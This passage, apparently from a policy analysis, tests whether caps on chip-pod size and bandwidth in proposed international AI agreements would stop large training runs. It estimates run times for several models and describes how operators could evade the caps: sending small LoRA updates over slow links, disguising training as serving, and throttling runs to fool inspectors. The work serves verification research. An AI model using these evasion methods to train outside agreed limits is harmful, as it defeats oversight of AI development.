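Only the TPU pod crosses the threshold within 100 days. Crossing it in that time would take about 2,900 H100s, 3,850 Ascend packages, 1,250 Ironwood chips or 1,160 GB300 GPUs (just over 16 racks). Training with 8-bit numbers could at most double the figures in the table, and the first four clusters would still fall far short.

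A cap on the number of chips allows more training with every generation of hardware, and raising the cap as well increases the amount further. A pod of 400 GB300 GPUs would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, nearly eight times as many as 128 H100s, and would reach 10^25 in under ten months.

### Real training runs in a small pod

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours allow a check that doesn't depend on an assumed utilisation. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is about 2.2 years on one of the company's 144-GPU decode units or about ten months on 400 H800s.

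Memory would also have been tight. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. V3's 671 billion parameters would need 10.7 TB, and 144 H800s have 11.5 TB. With the same recipe, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 26 TB, more than a whole GB300 rack has. An operator could move some of this data to the CPUs' memory or use a recipe that needs less memory, but either would probably slow training.

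Beam's pre-training, which used about 134,600 GPU-days, would take 2.9 years on 128 GB300s and 11 months on 400. A 2.9-year wait would deter most developers, but a government with a strong reason to cheat might accept 11 months.

Some capable models need less than that. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens. That training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which a pod of 400 GB300s could do in 72 days at 40 percent utilisation, or in a little over eight months at Beam's 11.5 percent. Before post-training, V4-Flash outperformed the older V3.2 on a wide range of benchmarks, although V3.2 uses almost three times as many parameters per token. Even V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. A pod that needs years to reach 10^25 operations may therefore produce a useful model much sooner.

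### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Post-training starts from an existing model and usually needs far less computation than training one from scratch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the H200 GPU-hours used to adapt a model for Indian languages. Continued pre-training took about 35,100 hours, supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) about 17,200, and the final reinforcement learning run 763. With a few smaller items, the total is about 53,200 hours, which a pod of 128 H200s could supply in about 17 days. The list leaves out failed runs and experiments, so the whole project used more.

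Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also reduces the memory needed. It freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix, trains two thin ones whose product is added to the original. A matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 numbers has 51.4 million weights, while two matrices of 7,168 by 16 have about 229,000 together, or 0.45 percent as many. The chips need gradients and running averages only for the thin matrices, so a cluster that can serve a model has much of the memory needed to adapt it.

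LoRA also makes an update small enough to send over a slow link. At two bytes per number, a full set of DeepSeek-V3's weights would take 124 days to cross the 125 KB/s boundary of the 2024 proposal. If LoRA were applied across the whole model and trained 0.45 percent as many numbers, the update would take about 13 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say LoRA might be a way to evade their limits.

### How much of reinforcement learning is generation

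Reinforcement learning involves generating attempts, grading them and updating the weights, and only the updates need backward passes and gradients.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements of the share of training time spent on generation. Earlier studies found that generation took roughly 70, 85 and more than 90 percent of each training step. In the survey's own tests, it took 49 percent, or 58 percent when the model wrote out long reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70 percent for outputs of up to 16,000 tokens. Most of these figures come from runs where the trainer waits for the slowest attempt, so they include some idle time.

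Reports on individual runs instead give the share of GPUs or of cost that went to each task. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's reinforcement learning, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs running inference for each one used for training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, with 43.8 percent going to generation, 43.5 percent to training and 12.7 percent to grading. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates computers through their screens, engineers split 512 H200s equally between training and generation.

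Smaller experiments fit in one serving-sized cluster. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes tests on 72 H800 GPUs, the number in one NVL72 rack, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) used 64 H200s for another model of the same size. *RLPE* (2026) trained a model to write prompts on five B200s, and each run took 9 to 14 hours.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Generating attempts | Grading | Share of |
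|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501 billion | about 10,500 GB300s | 80–84%, perhaps with some grading | not separate | GPUs |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | thousands of GPUs | 44% | 13% | cost |
| Qwen-CUA | 397 billion | 512 H200s | 50% | not given | GPUs |
| OrchestrRL | 14 billion | 72 H800s | 56% | not given | GPUs |
| RLPE | 9 billion | 5 B200s | 20% | 40% | GPUs |

The shares vary a lot, and Xiaomi's figures show that generation doesn't always dominate. But in all five runs, generation and grading together took at least half of the resources.

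The chip counts show how many GPUs a developer chose to use, which may be far more than the run needed. The Qwen-CUA run took about five days and 61,440 GPU-hours, which a pod of 128 H200s could supply in 20 days. The run would probably fit on the pod too. One training copy of the model occupied 64 GPUs and each replica that generated attempts occupied eight, so the pod could hold one training copy and eight replicas.

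Xiaomi's run was larger. At an assumed price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, $2.6 million buys 650,000 to 1.3 million GPU-hours, which 400 GPUs could supply in about 70 to 135 days. Over the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

### Why the size of a replica doesn't help

Gholipour and colleagues note that training runs generate attempts with the same inference engines that serve users, although generating attempts has extra requirements, such as recording the probability of each token. DeepSeek generates attempts with the same four-bit weights it uses in its public service, so that the model behaves identically in both. A cap that allows a serving replica therefore also allows this part of training, whether the replica has 8 chips or 320.

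Lowering the cap would not solve the problem. To make the Qwen-CUA run take a year, a regulator would have to limit the pod to seven H200s, but each replica that generated the run's attempts used eight.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from one or more teacher models, has the same property. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to merge more than ten of them into V4. The student generates answers, the teachers process them in forward passes, and only the student's update requires a backward pass. In the simplest form of distillation, the student trains on text that a teacher has written. The teacher's pods then do the same work as when they serve customers, so an inspector who watched only those pods could not tell the difference.

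These runs can also fall below a reporting threshold. Reflection describes Beam's reinforcement learning run as one of the largest by any open laboratory. The run's 10,500 GPUs had a combined 16-bit speed of about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly a quarter of the old US reporting threshold. They would have exceeded the threshold only if their 4-bit speed were counted.

The outside bandwidth limit restricts training in a way that a limit on pod size does not, because the generating chips need fresh weights. At four bits per parameter, a copy of Beam is about 250 GB. Sending it into a pod would take 23 days at 125 KB/s, or 35 hours at the 2 MB/s that a busy modern instance might need for its tokens. In the Qwen-CUA run, the generating replicas were never more than four updates behind the trainer, or about half an hour. An operator who spread such a run over several capped pods would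 have to use much older weights, send only LoRA updates, or wait for the periods when inspectors open the link to load models.

The limit also restricts more elaborate kinds of distillation. Reflection and DeepSeek pass the teacher's internal values for each token to the trainer, so the student can learn from the probability of every possible next token. With 6,144 values per token, as in Xiaomi's model, and two bytes per value, this takes about 12 KB per token. The token itself takes roughly two bytes. Training on text from an unchanging teacher requires neither these values nor fresh weights.

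*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said in 2024 that generating data might one day account for most of the cost of training, and acknowledged that interconnect limits would not prevent that. This has already happened with Beam, whose reinforcement learning used about 7.1 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pre-training. More than half of the combined total went to inference.

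A threshold based on a model's total training compute can count this work, at least if the developer reports it. *Thomson* (2026) applies the EU guidelines' hardware-based method, which uses the same formula as above, to several post-training runs. Each reinforcement learning stage had 32 additional B200s for grading, which *Thomson* counts as a separate block of training hardware.

### What a cap can still prevent

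Supporters of a pod cap can reply that its purpose is to stop large pre-training runs, and that it may do this well even if it stops nothing else. The 2024 proposal focuses on pre-training because the size of a pre-training run is sometimes a proxy for risk, and says that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference too. Under a cap of 128 H100s, a run of 10^25 operations would take more than six years unless the operator found a way to combine pods. Post-training starts from a base model, so a cap that kept anyone from pre-training better base models would also limit what post-training could achieve.

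The cap would also slow the largest reinforcement learning runs. If Reflection had to fit Beam's entire run into one pod of 400 GB300s, the run would take about two years instead of four weeks. If other pods could generate the attempts, one pod would still have to do the trainer's share of the work, which occupied about 1,640 to 2,140 GPUs, and the run would take roughly four to five months. This estimate assumes the generating pods receive new weights often enough, which a strict bandwidth limit would make difficult.

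The value of this defence depends on how much post-training can improve existing models. Reflection found that Beam's abilities kept improving as it spent more computation on reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose further work on whether reinforcement learning under interconnect limits could produce significant gains in capability.

Inspectors would also find it hard to enforce a ban on training inside a permitted pod. They could compare power use or chip activity with what they would expect from serving, but an operator could hide the difference by slowing the training. In the 2024 proposal's example, training uses 40 percent of the chips' peak speed and serving uses 20 percent. Slowing the training to match would double its duration, so the 20-day version of the Qwen-CUA run would take 40 days.
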